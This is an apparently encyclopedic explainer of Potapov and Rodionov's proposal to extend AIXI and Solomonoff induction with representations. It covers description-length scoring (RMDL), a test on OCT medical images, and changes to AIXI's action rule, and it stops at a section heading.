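# Potapov and Rodionov's proposal to add representations to universal intelligence models

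## What universal induction and AIXI leave out

Universal intelligence models are mathematical descriptions of agents that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program could produce. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter's time-bounded version would still need far more computation than any machine could supply, unless it considered only very short programs. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov proposed bringing such agents closer to practical use by giving them representations, which are reusable programs that capture what a whole class of inputs, such as images, has in common. Their paper, *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, appeared in the proceedings of the AGI 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence.

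### Basic concepts

A universal Turing machine can run any program. It reads the program as a string of bits and behaves like the special-purpose machine the program describes. There are many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and the same task may take a short program on one and a long program on another. Any statement about program length therefore depends on which machine is chosen, and the chosen machine is called the reference machine.

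The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, since no much shorter program will output them. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because some of the candidate programs run forever and no general test can identify them all in advance.

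In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on program lengths. Solomonoff induction gives a string $\alpha$ the probability

$$P_U(\alpha) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=\alpha} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where $U$ is the reference machine, $p$ runs over all the programs that output $\alpha$, and $l(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If just two programs output $\alpha$, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the sum is $2^{-10} + 2^{-12}$, or about 0.0012, and the shorter program supplies four fifths of it.

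The method predicts by keeping every program that agrees with the data so far and adding up the weights of the programs that predict each possible continuation. Suppose the data are a hundred alternating bits, 0101 and so on. A program that alternates forever might need 20 bits, and one that alternates for a hundred bits and then prints only 1s might need 35. Between those two, the forecast favours further alternation by $2^{15}$ to 1, or about 33,000 to 1. The method is universal because every program has non-zero weight, so it can learn any computable regularity. It also needs little data. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions on a deterministic computable sequence never exceeds a fixed multiple of that sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

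Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) extended the idea from prediction to action. Its agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a reward after each action. Before acting, it considers every program that could have generated its history of observations and actions, and weights those programs by length as Solomonoff did. It then works out what rewards each course of action would bring under each program, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Potapov and Rodionov call the agent AIξ.

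People who build working systems have mostly used a humbler relative, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It splits the program for a string $\alpha$ into a model $\mu$, which holds the regularities, and a remainder $\delta$, which holds the noise. The best model is the one that minimizes

$$l(\mu) + K(\alpha \mid \mu)$$

where $K(\alpha \mid \mu)$ is the length of the shortest remainder that lets the machine rebuild $\alpha$ from $\mu$. Take 1,000 flips of a biased coin that lands heads 100 times. A literal copy costs 1,000 bits. A model that puts the chance of heads at 10% might cost 20 bits, and a good code based on it then needs about 469 bits for the flips, for a total of 489. A model that memorized every flip would leave no noise at all, but would itself cost about as much as the literal copy. MDL keeps one model where Solomonoff induction keeps all of them, and Potapov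 and Rodionov regard it as a rough approximation for that reason.

### The critique

Potapov and Rodionov first object that optimality proofs for computable versions of universal agents hold only up to a constant slowdown factor, which can be enormous. Hutter's own time-bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, is an example. It competes with all programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per decision, and Hutter puts its running time at the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 1{,}000$, which is 125 bytes or roughly one sentence of English text, the factor is about $10^{301}$. It is called constant because it does not grow as the history gets longer. Hutter's earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies a similar bound to chess, where the universal agent outplays any brute-force strategy that takes time $t$, provided the agent gets $2^l$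 times as long.

An agent might remove the factor by rewriting its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, is designed to rewrite itself once it has proved that the change will raise its future rewards. Potapov and Rodionov accept the idea in principle, but point out that an agent with no prior knowledge could take a very long time to improve itself.

Next comes the choice of reference machine. Any universal machine $U$ can run on another, $V$, with the help of an emulator: a program $u$ such that $V$, given $u$ followed by $p$, does what $U$ does with $p$. Every program for $U$ thus has a counterpart for $V$ that is longer by $l(u)$ bits, and so

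$$P_U(\alpha) \le 2^{l(u)} P_V(\alpha)$$

with a matching inequality in the other direction. If the emulator takes 1,000 bits, the probability of a string on $U$ can exceed its probability on $V$ by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, again about $10^{301}$. This is a ceiling, and many strings will shift by much less.

With enough data, the choice of reference machine stops mattering for prediction, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose the machine gives the correct explanation a 1,000-bit penalty relative to a rival. If each observation is twice as likely under the correct explanation, the agent needs 1,000 observations before the two explanations are equally probable. If each is only 1% more likely, it needs about 70,000. An agent has to collect these observations by acting in the world, and it may not survive long enough to do so.

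The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem for AIXI than the 2012 paper supposed. Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can mislead the agent permanently. They construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment in which any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, it can't distinguish that environment from the ordinary ones, so the environment's weight never falls. With their parameter set to 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent puts about 91% on the punishing environment and expects at most 0.09 from disobeying, so it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from following the policy. More data cannot help, because the agent never disobeys and so never sees that it wouldn't be punished. One proposed fix is to require a machine with a short emulator on some agreed reference machine, but, as *Nonparametric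 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, that only moves the choice to the agreed machine.

Potapov and Rodionov saw this dependence on the choice of machine as an opportunity. If the choice acts as prior knowledge, a designer can pick a machine on which the regularities of the actual world have short programs. They credit the idea to earlier authors, including Solomonoff. Leike and Hutter's result is a reason for caution, because the choice of machine can introduce a harmful bias as easily as a helpful one.

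For Potapov and Rodionov, the central obstacle is that the agent looks for programs that produce its entire history, whichever machine is chosen. If it has seen 10,000 photographs, the shortest program for all of them may well contain routines for edges, shadows and faces, so an ideal agent with unlimited time loses nothing. But those routines are mixed with the details of individual scenes in one long program. When another photograph arrives, AIXI is defined to search for programs that output all 10,001, not to extract the general routines and apply them to the new one. The agent therefore has no separate representation of what it has learned about photographs as a class that it could store, reuse or improve.

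Unlike universal induction, practical image analysis relies on a programmer to decide in advance how images will be described. The software then searches for the best description of each image. The designer might specify regions, a smooth brightness function for each region, and a noise term. The software uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle to choose among the possible descriptions, trading the number of regions against the amount of noise left over. Narrowing the search this way makes such systems fast, but it also prevents them from learning anything outside the scheme. If the left half of every picture mirrors the right half, a scheme of regions and brightness functions cannot express this symmetry, however many pictures the system processes. Potapov and Rodionov describe these hand-made schemes as spaces of models with a large inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference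 for some explanations before any data arrive.

Potapov and Rodionov want the speed of such schemes without their blind spots, in an agent that is "universal, but biased towards our world." *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the value of this bias by arguing that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, because agents that start with considerable knowledge about Earth do better here. Google's driving system would, however, do worse than universal AI in environments unrelated to driving.

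### A universal core with a cognitive bias

The proposal belonged to a larger programme. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) compares cognitive architectures with universal agents. Cognitive architectures, which combine modules for functions such as perception, memory and planning, run efficiently but can build only restricted kinds of models. Universal agents can model anything computable but are too slow to be practical. The four researchers doubt that any combination of restricted modules will add up to a universal learner, and they compare the modules to the automata that preceded the computer, each of which embodied a single algorithm. So they start from a universal core and add the familiar cognitive functions to it. Some additions are priors, which make certain explanations likelier from the outset, and others are search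 heuristics, which guide where the agent looks first, but neither kind may rule anything out.

On this view, perception saves a universal agent time but does not let it do anything it could not do eventually. For an image whose model runs to millions of bits, Potapov and colleagues put the number of alternatives at far more than $10^{100000}$. A million bits already allow $2^{1000000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301030}$. This count assumes blind enumeration, and many of the bits are noise, which a program can read off the image once it has a model. Even without most of the bits, there would still be too many combinations for any computer to work through.

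Planning also saves time. A planner reuses its most recent search instead of starting over, and it reasons about distant events in coarse steps, such as going to the airport, rather than individual movements. Memory stores models so that the agent doesn't have to rebuild them at every moment. Potapov and Rodionov admit that only part of this has a mathematical form. Representation is their best-developed case, and they know of no theory that would let an agent invent search heuristics of every kind.

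Potapov and Rodionov also doubt that the universal core is complete. They suggest that if two AIXI*tl* agents play rock-paper-scissors many times, the one with more computing power will win, presumably because it can predict the other's moves. A trivial player that picks at random breaks even on average against any opponent. Choosing at random can therefore work better than calculating against a stronger opponent, but AIXI's definition makes no use of random choice. This thought experiment does not contradict Hutter's theorems, which do not guarantee success against every opponent. The situation it describes is common, though, because the world always contains more computing power than the agent.

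Potapov and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully specify good values in advance. They reason that an agent whose only goal is to survive cannot learn from its own death, and that the pains, pleasures and curiosity that might guide it are rules of thumb that sometimes mislead it. They think the agent must either start with a strong bias in its values or learn better ones during its life.

### AIXI as an ideal, and an approximation that runs

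A defender of AIXI can answer that much of this criticism treats a definition as if it were a design for a machine. Hutter offered AIXI as a possible mathematical definition of the AI problem and named its uncomputability as the major drawback. Ten months before the Oxford conference, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) still presented it as a mathematical theory. The reply is partly fair, but Potapov and Rodionov do not reject the ideal. They ask what must be added before anyone can build something like it. The ideal has also lost some of its standing since then, because Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of reference machine.

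By 2012, Veness, Ng and colleagues had already built a working agent that answered the charge that AIXI could not guide practice. Their paper, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), replaced both of the parts that made AIXI impossible to run. For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. For learning, it replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which estimate the next bit from a limited number of the most recent bits. In their experiments the limit was between 32 and 96 bits, with a little more for the later bits of each observation. Simpler trees get more weight, so the agent keeps AIXI's preference for short explanations. The time it needs to process a new observation does not grow with the length of its history.

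Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, three-card poker and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent started without a model of any of them. It matched or beat two rival learning algorithms wherever a comparison was possible, and came close to optimal play on every problem except Pacman, for which the best policy is unknown. It needed from 2,500 cycles of experience for one maze to 5 million for poker. In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. In rock-paper-scissors, it learned to exploit an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it. This result doesn't answer the objection about AIXI*tl*, because the opponent was weaker than the agent.

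Unlike AIXI, the agent is not universal. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them, but a suffix tree of this depth would do no better than chance. Veness and colleagues state that their agent will do poorly wherever a tree of bounded depth predicts poorly, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. One remedy they suggest is a richer kind of tree that uses the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history instead of the latest bits, though someone still has to choose the questions.

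## How to define a representation and measure its quality

Suppose an agent has received 100 strings of 1,000 bits each. All of them begin with the same 900 random-looking bits, and each ends with 100 random bits of its own. A program that prints a single string can't be much shorter than the string itself, so describing the strings one at a time takes about 100,000 bits. A program that prints all of them needs only one copy of the shared 900 bits. With 10,000 bits for the endings, its length is 10,900 bits, ignoring small overheads such as the instructions that join the pieces.

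Potapov and Rodionov derive their principle from this gap. If a history consists of substrings $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, such as successive images, then normally

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i) \gg K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n)$$

because the substrings have a lot of information in common and separate descriptions repeat it every time. An agent that cut its history into images and modelled each one from scratch would therefore end up with poor models. Yet practical vision systems do handle images one at a time, and they are fast for that reason.

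The way out is to move the shared information into a program $S$ and to treat $S$ as already known when describing each string. A string then costs only $K(\alpha_i \mid S)$, the length of the shortest input that makes $S$ output it. The program adds its own length, $l(S)$, to the bill once:

$$K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n) \approx \min_S \left[\, l(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i \mid S) \right]$$

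For the 100 strings, $S$ holds the common 900 bits and appends its input to them. Each string then needs a 100-bit input, so the total is again 10,900 bits. This keeps nearly all of the joint program's savings in length, but the agent can now work on each string separately.

### The definition and the two-part principle

Potapov and Rodionov define a representation as follows. A program $S$ for a universal machine $U$ is a representation of a collection of strings $A$ if, for every $\alpha$ in $A$, there are binary strings $\mu$ and $\delta$ such that

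$$U(S\mu\delta) = \alpha$$

The string $\mu\delta$ is the description of $\alpha$ within $S$. As in ordinary MDL, $\mu$ is the model and $\delta$ is the noise. Potapov and Rodionov regard this as an exact version of what the vision scientist David Marr meant by a representation.

The representational MDL (RMDL) principle uses description length to make two choices. Within a given representation, the best model of a string is the one that minimizes

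$$l(\mu) + K(\alpha \mid S\mu)$$

and the best representation of a whole collection is the one that minimizes

$$l(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i \mid S)$$

Recent work on software agents uses much the same sum. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a web agent that builds a library of reusable skills and prunes it at regular intervals to minimize the total length of the skills plus the lengths of the shortest programs that reproduce the agent's past successes using those skills. A skill that helps with only a few tasks adds more length to the library than it saves in the programs, so pruning tends to remove it.

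### What the score rules out

The definition alone is very permissive. A program that copies its input to its output is a representation of any collection, since every string can serve as its own description. *Investigation of OCT Images Descriptions on the Base of Representational MDL Principle* (Gurov and Potapov, 2009) calls this the simplest representation and a useless one. A lookup table, at the other extreme, stores all 100 strings inside $S$ and takes a number from 1 to 100 as its input, for which seven bits are enough.

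| Representation | Length of $S$ (bits) | Bits per description | Total for 100 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | about 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Lookup table | 100,000 | 7 | 100,700 |
| Shared part | 900 | 100 | 10,900 |

All three programs satisfy the definition, but the one that holds the shared part has a total length about a ninth that of either of the others. The total must include the length of $S$, because on description lengths alone the lookup table would easily score best, with 700 bits against 10,000. Similarly, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, a neural network could in principle hold an entire body of text in a single very precise weight. Penalties on the size or number of weights can miss this, but a count of all the information in the network includes it.

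A better lookup table could store the common 900 bits once, followed by the 100 endings, for a program of 10,900 bits. The seven-bit numbers bring its total to 11,600, only 700 bits worse than the shared-part program. The gap widens as the collection grows, because longer tables need longer numbers. For 10,000 such strings, it would be about 140,000 bits on a total of roughly a million. But the two programs differ far more in usefulness than in score. Given a 101st string with the same opening, the shared-part program can output it from 100 bits of input, while the table can't output it at all.

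The score does not directly reward this, since it covers only the strings already in the collection. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for libraries of program parts. Classic methods choose the parts that best compress the programs seen so far, while the alternative is to predict which programs will come next and choose parts that would shorten them. RMDL is like the classic methods. How far it favours representations that generalize depends on how closely future strings resemble past ones and on whether the collection is large enough that memorizing it would take many bits.

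Another difficulty is that $S$ can't always hold what the strings have in common. In the example the common part is itself a string, so a program can store it. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, gives a counterexample: a point and a line through it, chosen at random on a plane whose coordinates are $n$-bit numbers from a finite field. Take $n = 1{,}000$. The point and the line each need 2,000 bits, but together they need only 3,000, because once the line is known, 1,000 bits are enough to locate the point on it. So the two share about 1,000 bits of information, but no 1,000-bit string contains it. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) gives the result in a form that applies directly to RMDL: no string of about $n$ bits reduces the description lengths of the point and the line to about $n$ bits each.

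A program can still reach the minimum of 3,000 bits here by storing the whole line, after which describing the line takes almost no extra bits and describing the point takes 1,000. The formula still holds, but $S$ now contains one of the two objects rather than what they have in common. Potapov and Rodionov expect their approximation to hold but don't prove it. It should be fairly accurate numerically, because $S$ can always be the shortest program for the entire collection, with a short number to pick out each string. Whether the best $S$ will look like general knowledge depends on the data, so the formula cannot guarantee it.

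### Why the representation and the model stay separate

Potapov and Rodionov keep $S$ and $\mu$ separate because $S$ describes a class of problems, while $\mu$ describes one instance of that class. For a single string, the two could be merged into one larger model, since $S$, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are placed one after another on the machine's tape. Potapov and Rodionov accept that any code with three or more parts for an individual string can be rearranged into two parts.

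Putting shared code in $S$ shortens the total description when there are many strings. Suppose an agent records 1,000 flips from each of 100 biased coins. A program that decodes compressed coin flips might take 500 bits, and the bias of a particular coin might take 20. If every coin's model includes the decoder, the models take 520 bits each, or 52,000 altogether. If the decoder is in $S$, it takes 500 bits once and the biases take 2,000, for a total of 2,500. The compressed flips take the same space either way. With the decoder in $S$, the agent also has to find only a 20-bit model when another coin arrives, instead of a 520-bit one.

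### What changes with the reference machine

A representation biases the agent towards some explanations, much as the choice of reference machine does, but Potapov and Rodionov point to several differences. An agent has one reference machine, whereas it can use different representations for sight and hearing, or even for different parts of an image, and learn new ones during its life. A representation can also be Turing-incomplete, so it cannot express every computable regularity. The agent is still universal as long as it can search for other representations among all programs.

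The choice of machine still affects which representation scores best, but it leaves the models alone. Let $S$ be a representation for machine $U$, and let $u$ be the emulator that makes machine $V$ behave like $U$. Then $S' = uS$ is a representation for $V$, because

$$V(uS\mu\delta) = U(S\mu\delta) = \alpha$$

Every description that works with $S$ on $U$ works unchanged with $S'$ on $V$. Since its length is also unchanged, the best model for a string stays the same after the switch. Only the program becomes longer, by the length of the emulator.

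If switching machines lengthened every representation's program by the same amount, their ranking would not change. The ranking can change when one representation has a shorter program on the new machine. Suppose that on machine $U$, representation A has a 3,000-bit program and leaves 50,000 bits of descriptions, while B has a 3,800-bit program and leaves 49,500. A is better because its total is 53,000 bits, compared with 53,300 for B. If machine $V$ has B's main operations built in, B's program might need only 500 bits there while A's still needs 3,000. B is then better, with a total of 50,000 bits compared with 53,000 for A.

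Moving shared information into $S$ also limits how much the choice of machine can affect the total description length. An agent that describes 100 images from scratch may have to include the emulator in every description, so a 1,000-bit emulator could change the total by up to 100,000 bits. If the agent puts the emulator into $S$, those 1,000 bits are counted only once.

### A test on medical images

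No one can compute the RMDL score exactly, because it contains Kolmogorov complexities. Researchers can instead write a few representations by hand, give each a formula for code length, and compare the totals. Gurov and Potapov did this for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to image the fine internal structure of tissue without cutting it. They wanted an objective criterion because human vision is not adapted to such images, and existing methods of analysis relied on features picked by hand for particular tissues and diseases.

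Their plain representation, $S_0$, treats every pixel's brightness as an independent draw from a single distribution. The length of an image $f$ is then

$$L_0(f) = |G|\,H(f) + N_b \log_2 N_b$$

where $|G|$ is the number of pixels, $H(f)$ is the entropy of the brightness values (the average number of bits per pixel that an ideal code needs), and $N_b$ is the number of different brightness values. The product $N_b \log_2 N_b$ pays for the code table.

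The region representation, $S_1$, divides the image into regions $G_1, \dots, G_d$, each with its own brightness distribution:

$$L_1(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( |G_i|\,H(f_i) + N_b \log_2 N_b + |\partial G_i| \log_2 N_d \right)$$

Here $|\partial G_i|$ is the number of points on the region's border, and $N_d$ is the number of directions in which the border can continue from one point to the next. Gurov and Potapov used eight directions, so each border point takes three bits to encode.

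The gradient representation, $S_2$, also allows brightness to vary smoothly within a region. It fits a linear function $g_i$ to each region and encodes only the residuals $r_i$, the differences between the actual brightness and the fitted values:

$$L_2(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( |G_i|\,H(r_i) + N_b \log_2 N_b + \frac{m_i}{2} \log_2 |G_i| + |\partial G_i| \log_2 N_d \right)$$

where $m_i$ is the number of parameters in the function. Three parameters for a region of 10,000 pixels cost about 20 bits.

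These formulas penalize needless borders. With 256 brightness levels, each extra region needs another code table of 2,048 bits. A dividing line 500 points long adds 3,000 more, since the formula counts it once for the region on each side. Splitting a region of 10,000 pixels therefore shortens the total description only if it lowers the entropy by more than about half a bit per pixel. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets a good deal of later work on image segmentation in the same way, as a search for parts with short codes. Segmentation by description length was already well known in 2009, but Gurov and Potapov claimed novelty for using the score to compare the representations themselves and for allowing for smooth changes of brightness.

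They found the regions by starting with many small ones and repeatedly merging the pair that saved the most bits. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a very similar procedure for clustering data, which stops when no merger saves more bits, and applies it to patches of natural images. The method is fast but greedy, so a merger that looks best early on may block a better division later. Gurov and Potapov acknowledge that their search does not find the best descriptions, so the lengths they report are upper limits on the true minimums.

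They published the lengths for five images. The first two show layered tissue from the cervix, and the other three contain insertions, which are patches of different material within the tissue.

| Image | $S_0$, plain (bits) | $S_1$, regions (bits) | $S_2$, gradients (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212,204 | 184,672 | 175,096 |
| 2 | 231,201 | 212,268 | 207,864 |
| 3 | 235,566 | 219,641 | 215,066 |
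| 4 | 236,421 | 213,105 | 206,204 |
| 5 | 225,355 | 199,267 | 194,743 |
| Total | 1,140,747 | 1,028,953 | 998,973 |

The order was the same for all 20 images they tested. On average, descriptions in $S_0$ were 1.10 times as long as in $S_1$, and those in $S_1$ were 1.03 times as long as in $S_2$. Gradients help because tissue absorbs light, so a uniform layer looks darker with depth. $S_1$ tends to cut such a layer into false sublayers of roughly constant brightness, while $S_2$ can describe the fading with a few parameters and keep the layer whole.

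These totals leave out $l(S)$, the length of the representation itself, which the principle requires. Gurov and Potapov say that their three programs do not differ much in length, but they did not measure them. In the table, $S_2$ saves 29,980 bits over $S_1$ on these five images, so it is better unless its program is at least that much longer (about 3.7 kilobytes). Only the program that rebuilds an image from its description counts, not the software that searches for regions. Turning the $S_1$ program into the $S_2$ program would take little more than adding code to evaluate a linear function, so the omission is unlikely to have changed the result.

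It would matter much more for current methods. Researchers now use deep networks to find retinal layers in OCT images, and *TAPE* (2026) adapts large pre-trained models to the task. If such a network served as the representation, its weights would be part of $l(S)$. The 29,980 bits that $S_2$ saved would be enough to store fewer than a thousand 32-bit weights, so a large network would need either a very large collection of images or a very compact encoding to save more bits than its weights add.

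Part of the 2009 ranking also follows from the formulas. $S_2$ can reproduce any description in $S_1$ by using flat functions, which adds about 20 bits per region, and $S_1$ can reproduce any description in $S_0$ by treating the whole image as one region and encoding its outline. With a perfect search, the richer representations could therefore give descriptions longer by at most these small amounts, so the informative result is how much shorter the descriptions became. A 10% reduction from dividing the image into regions is good evidence that the regions are real. The further 3% reduction with $S_2$ is less certain, because a better search might have shortened the descriptions in $S_1$ and $S_2$ by different amounts.

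A shorter description does not guarantee that the regions match the anatomy better. Gurov and Potapov judged the regions by eye and found them plausible. The regions were horizontal in both representations, like tissue layers, although the algorithm did not favour that direction. Volynsky, Gurov and Potapov report in *Investigation of Image Representations in Optical Coherent Tomography Using Information Criteria* that the score also agreed with experts' opinions of how adequate the segmentations were.

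The best representation depends on the collection. Gurov and Potapov note that $S_0$ would be the best of the three for an image of pure white noise, since borders and gradients would add bits without saving any. In *Comparative analysis of structural representations of images*, Potapov (2008) had already used the RMDL score to compare several segmentation algorithms on ordinary pictures, and found that the best one for aerospace images was not the best one for indoor scenes. He also compared sets of shapes for describing contours. Straight segments and second-order curves, such as arcs of circles and ellipses, were worth including, but more complicated curves were of little use.

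Gurov and Potapov suggest using this dependence for diagnosis. If each type of tissue has a representation that suits it best, a computer could identify the tissue in a new image by finding which representation gives the shortest description.

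## How to put representations into the AIXI agent

Potapov and Rodionov start from AIXI's rule for choosing an action and simplify it until a representation fits in. In slightly condensed notation, the rule for cycle $k$ is

$$y_k = \arg\max_{Y}\;\max_{p\,\in\,P(Y)}\;\sum_{q\,\in\,Q} 2^{-l(q)}\,V^{pq}_{km_k}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of environment programs $q$ that fit the history. Given the agent's past actions $y_{<k}$, each one outputs exactly the inputs $x_{<k}$, including rewards, that the agent received before cycle $k$. Each $p$ is a policy, a program that turns inputs into actions. The set $P(Y)$ contains the policies that reproduce the agent's past actions and then output $Y$ as the next one. Hutter defines $V^{pq}_{km_k}$ as the total reward from cycle $k$ to a planning horizon $m_k$ when $p$ and $q$ interact. The agent finds the policy with the highest weighted sum and takes that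 policy's next action.

Suppose two environment programs fit the history, one of 20 bits and one of 22, so the shorter has four times the weight. Going left would earn a reward of 3 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer. Going right would earn 2 under the shorter and 8 under the longer. The weighted average reward is 2.4 for left and 3.2 for right, so AIXI goes right.

### Keeping one environment program

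Potapov and Rodionov first discard every environment program except the shortest:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{Y}\;\max_{p\,\in\,P(Y)} V^{p\,q_{opt}}_{km_k}, \qquad q_{opt} = \arg\min_{q\,\in\,Q} l(q)$$

In the example, the agent now ignores the 22-bit program and goes left, because 3 is more than 2. Potapov and Rodionov make this change for simplicity and leave discussion of its drawbacks to a companion paper, *Differences between Kolmogorov Complexity and Solomonoff Probability*, by Potapov, Andrew Svitenkov and Yurii Vinogradov. That paper follows theirs in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012).

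Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov trained small neural networks to forecast the yearly number of sunspots from data up to 1979. Each run of their search produced many networks. They compared the forecast from the network that had the shortest total description with an average of all the networks' forecasts, weighted by description length as in Solomonoff induction. The table gives the mean squared errors.

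| Run | One model, 1980–88 | Average, 1980–88 | One model, 1980–2001 | Average, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 795 | 4,010 | 3,078 |
| 2 | 904 | 815 | 3,359 | 2,926 |
| 3 | 907 | 875 | 3,956 | 3,705 |

The average did better every time and took almost no extra computation, since the search had to generate the other networks anyway. The size of the gain is less certain. Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov conclude that averaging cut the error by 10% to 50%, depending on the data, but in the third run here the reductions were only 4% and 6%.

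Theory also favours averaging. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) proved that a predictor that uses one model at a time converges on the truth if the truth is among its candidates. However, its error bound is exponentially worse than that of Bayesian averaging. According to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the bound is of order $1/w$ for one model and $\ln(1/w)$ for the average, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true explanation. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, $1/w$ is about a million and $\ln(1/w)$ is about 14.

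The reason is easiest to see when every candidate is deterministic and the data are bits. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, and an agent with one model may have to rule them out one at a time. In a weighted vote, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes at most about 20 mistakes. These are worst cases, and the gap is much smaller in the sunspot forecasts.

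For an agent that acts, the greater loss from using only the best model may be in exploration. Suppose that a familiar action yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle, 100 cycles remain, and an untried action yields either 1 or 0 per cycle, with equal weight on each. Staying with the familiar action yields 50. Trying the other once, and keeping it only if it yields 1, gives a total of 100 or 49.5, which averages about 75. An agent that weighs both possibilities therefore tries the new action without any built-in curiosity. An agent whose only model predicts a reward of 0 never tries it. Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov make this argument in general terms and conclude that it is "inadmissible" for a general agent to use only the best model, although Potapov had co-authored the earlier paper that made this simplification.

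An agent with one model can still do well in favourable conditions. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested an agent that acts on the simplest environment it has not yet ruled out. In a small maze with one reliable source of reward, it clearly beat an agent that began by treating every location of the reward as equally likely. But it counted locations near the start as simpler and so searched them first, while the other agent often went deep into the maze before checking them. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the same rule fails in noisy environments, because no observation can rule out a noisy explanation.

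As a compromise, Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov suggest that an agent could group models that share a structure and differ only in their parameters, rather than discard the weaker ones. The agent would then store the structure with a probability distribution over the parameters. They leave the theory of such "uncertain" models to future work.

### Cutting the history into segments

With a single environment program to find, Potapov and Rodionov divide the input history into consecutive segments. They replace $q_{opt}$ with a shared representation $S$ and a short model $q_i$ for each segment:

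$$U(Sq_iy_{<k}) = x_{m_i+1:m_{i+1}}$$

where segment $i$ runs from input $m_i+1$ to input $m_{i+1}$. (They place the last cut at $k$, but it should be at $k-1$, since the agent has not yet received input $k$.) As before, the agent can split each $q_i$ into a regular part $\mu_i$ and noise $\delta_i$.

The purpose is to shrink the search. Let $S$ be 10 bits long, and let three segments have models of 10 bits each. A joint search covers $2^{10} \times 2^{30} = 2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the agent can search for each model separately, then for each of the $2^{10}$ candidate representations it tries $2^{10}$ models on each of three segments. That makes $3 \times 2^{20}$ trials, or about 3.1 million, which is some 350,000 times fewer. Once the agent has settled on $S$, a fourth segment adds only 1,024 trials. In general, the cost falls from

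$$2^{l(S)}\prod_i 2^{l(q_i)} \quad\text{to}\quad 2^{l(S)}\sum_i 2^{l(q_i)}$$

The factor $2^{l(S)}$ appears in both expressions, so splitting the history does not make the search for the representation any easier. With a 500-bit program such as the coin-flip decoder in the previous section, the total would still be beyond any computer. The method helps only once the agent has a good $S$, whether from a designer, by luck or by building it from smaller pieces.

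The calculation also assumes that the boundaries between segments are given. A vision system receives separate images, but a universal agent receives one continuous stream, and there are 498,501 ways to divide 1,000 inputs into three consecutive segments. Potapov and Rodionov mention speech, in which the boundaries between words are not marked in advance, and suggest treating the boundaries as part of the model. They do not include the search for these boundaries in the calculation.

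The segments must also be nearly independent given $S$, so that $l(S) + \sum_i l(q_i)$ comes close to the length of the best single program. Otherwise the separate models are longer, and the search for them grows. Potapov and Rodionov concede that this form of segmentation "is not universal." For example, it can fail on a stream that alternates between two unrelated sources, such as a camera and a microphone, because every consecutive segment mixes the two, while the natural division is by source.

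Each small model takes the agent's whole action history as input. Potapov and Rodionov doubt that the model needs all of it and suggest a representation for past actions, but they do not develop one.

A year later, Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, restored the weighted sum that they had dropped. They now summed over sets of segment models:

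$$y_k = \arg\max_{Y}\;\max_{p\,\in\,P(Y)}\;\sum_{\{q_i\}\,\in\,Q_S} 2^{-l(\{q_i\})}\,V^{p\{q_i\}}_{km_k}$$

Here $Q_S$ contains every set of models from which $S$ reproduces the agent's inputs. The agent can again weigh rival explanations that $S$ can express, so it can value exploration. But it still relies on one representation, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about $S$ itself.

### Predicting with higher levels

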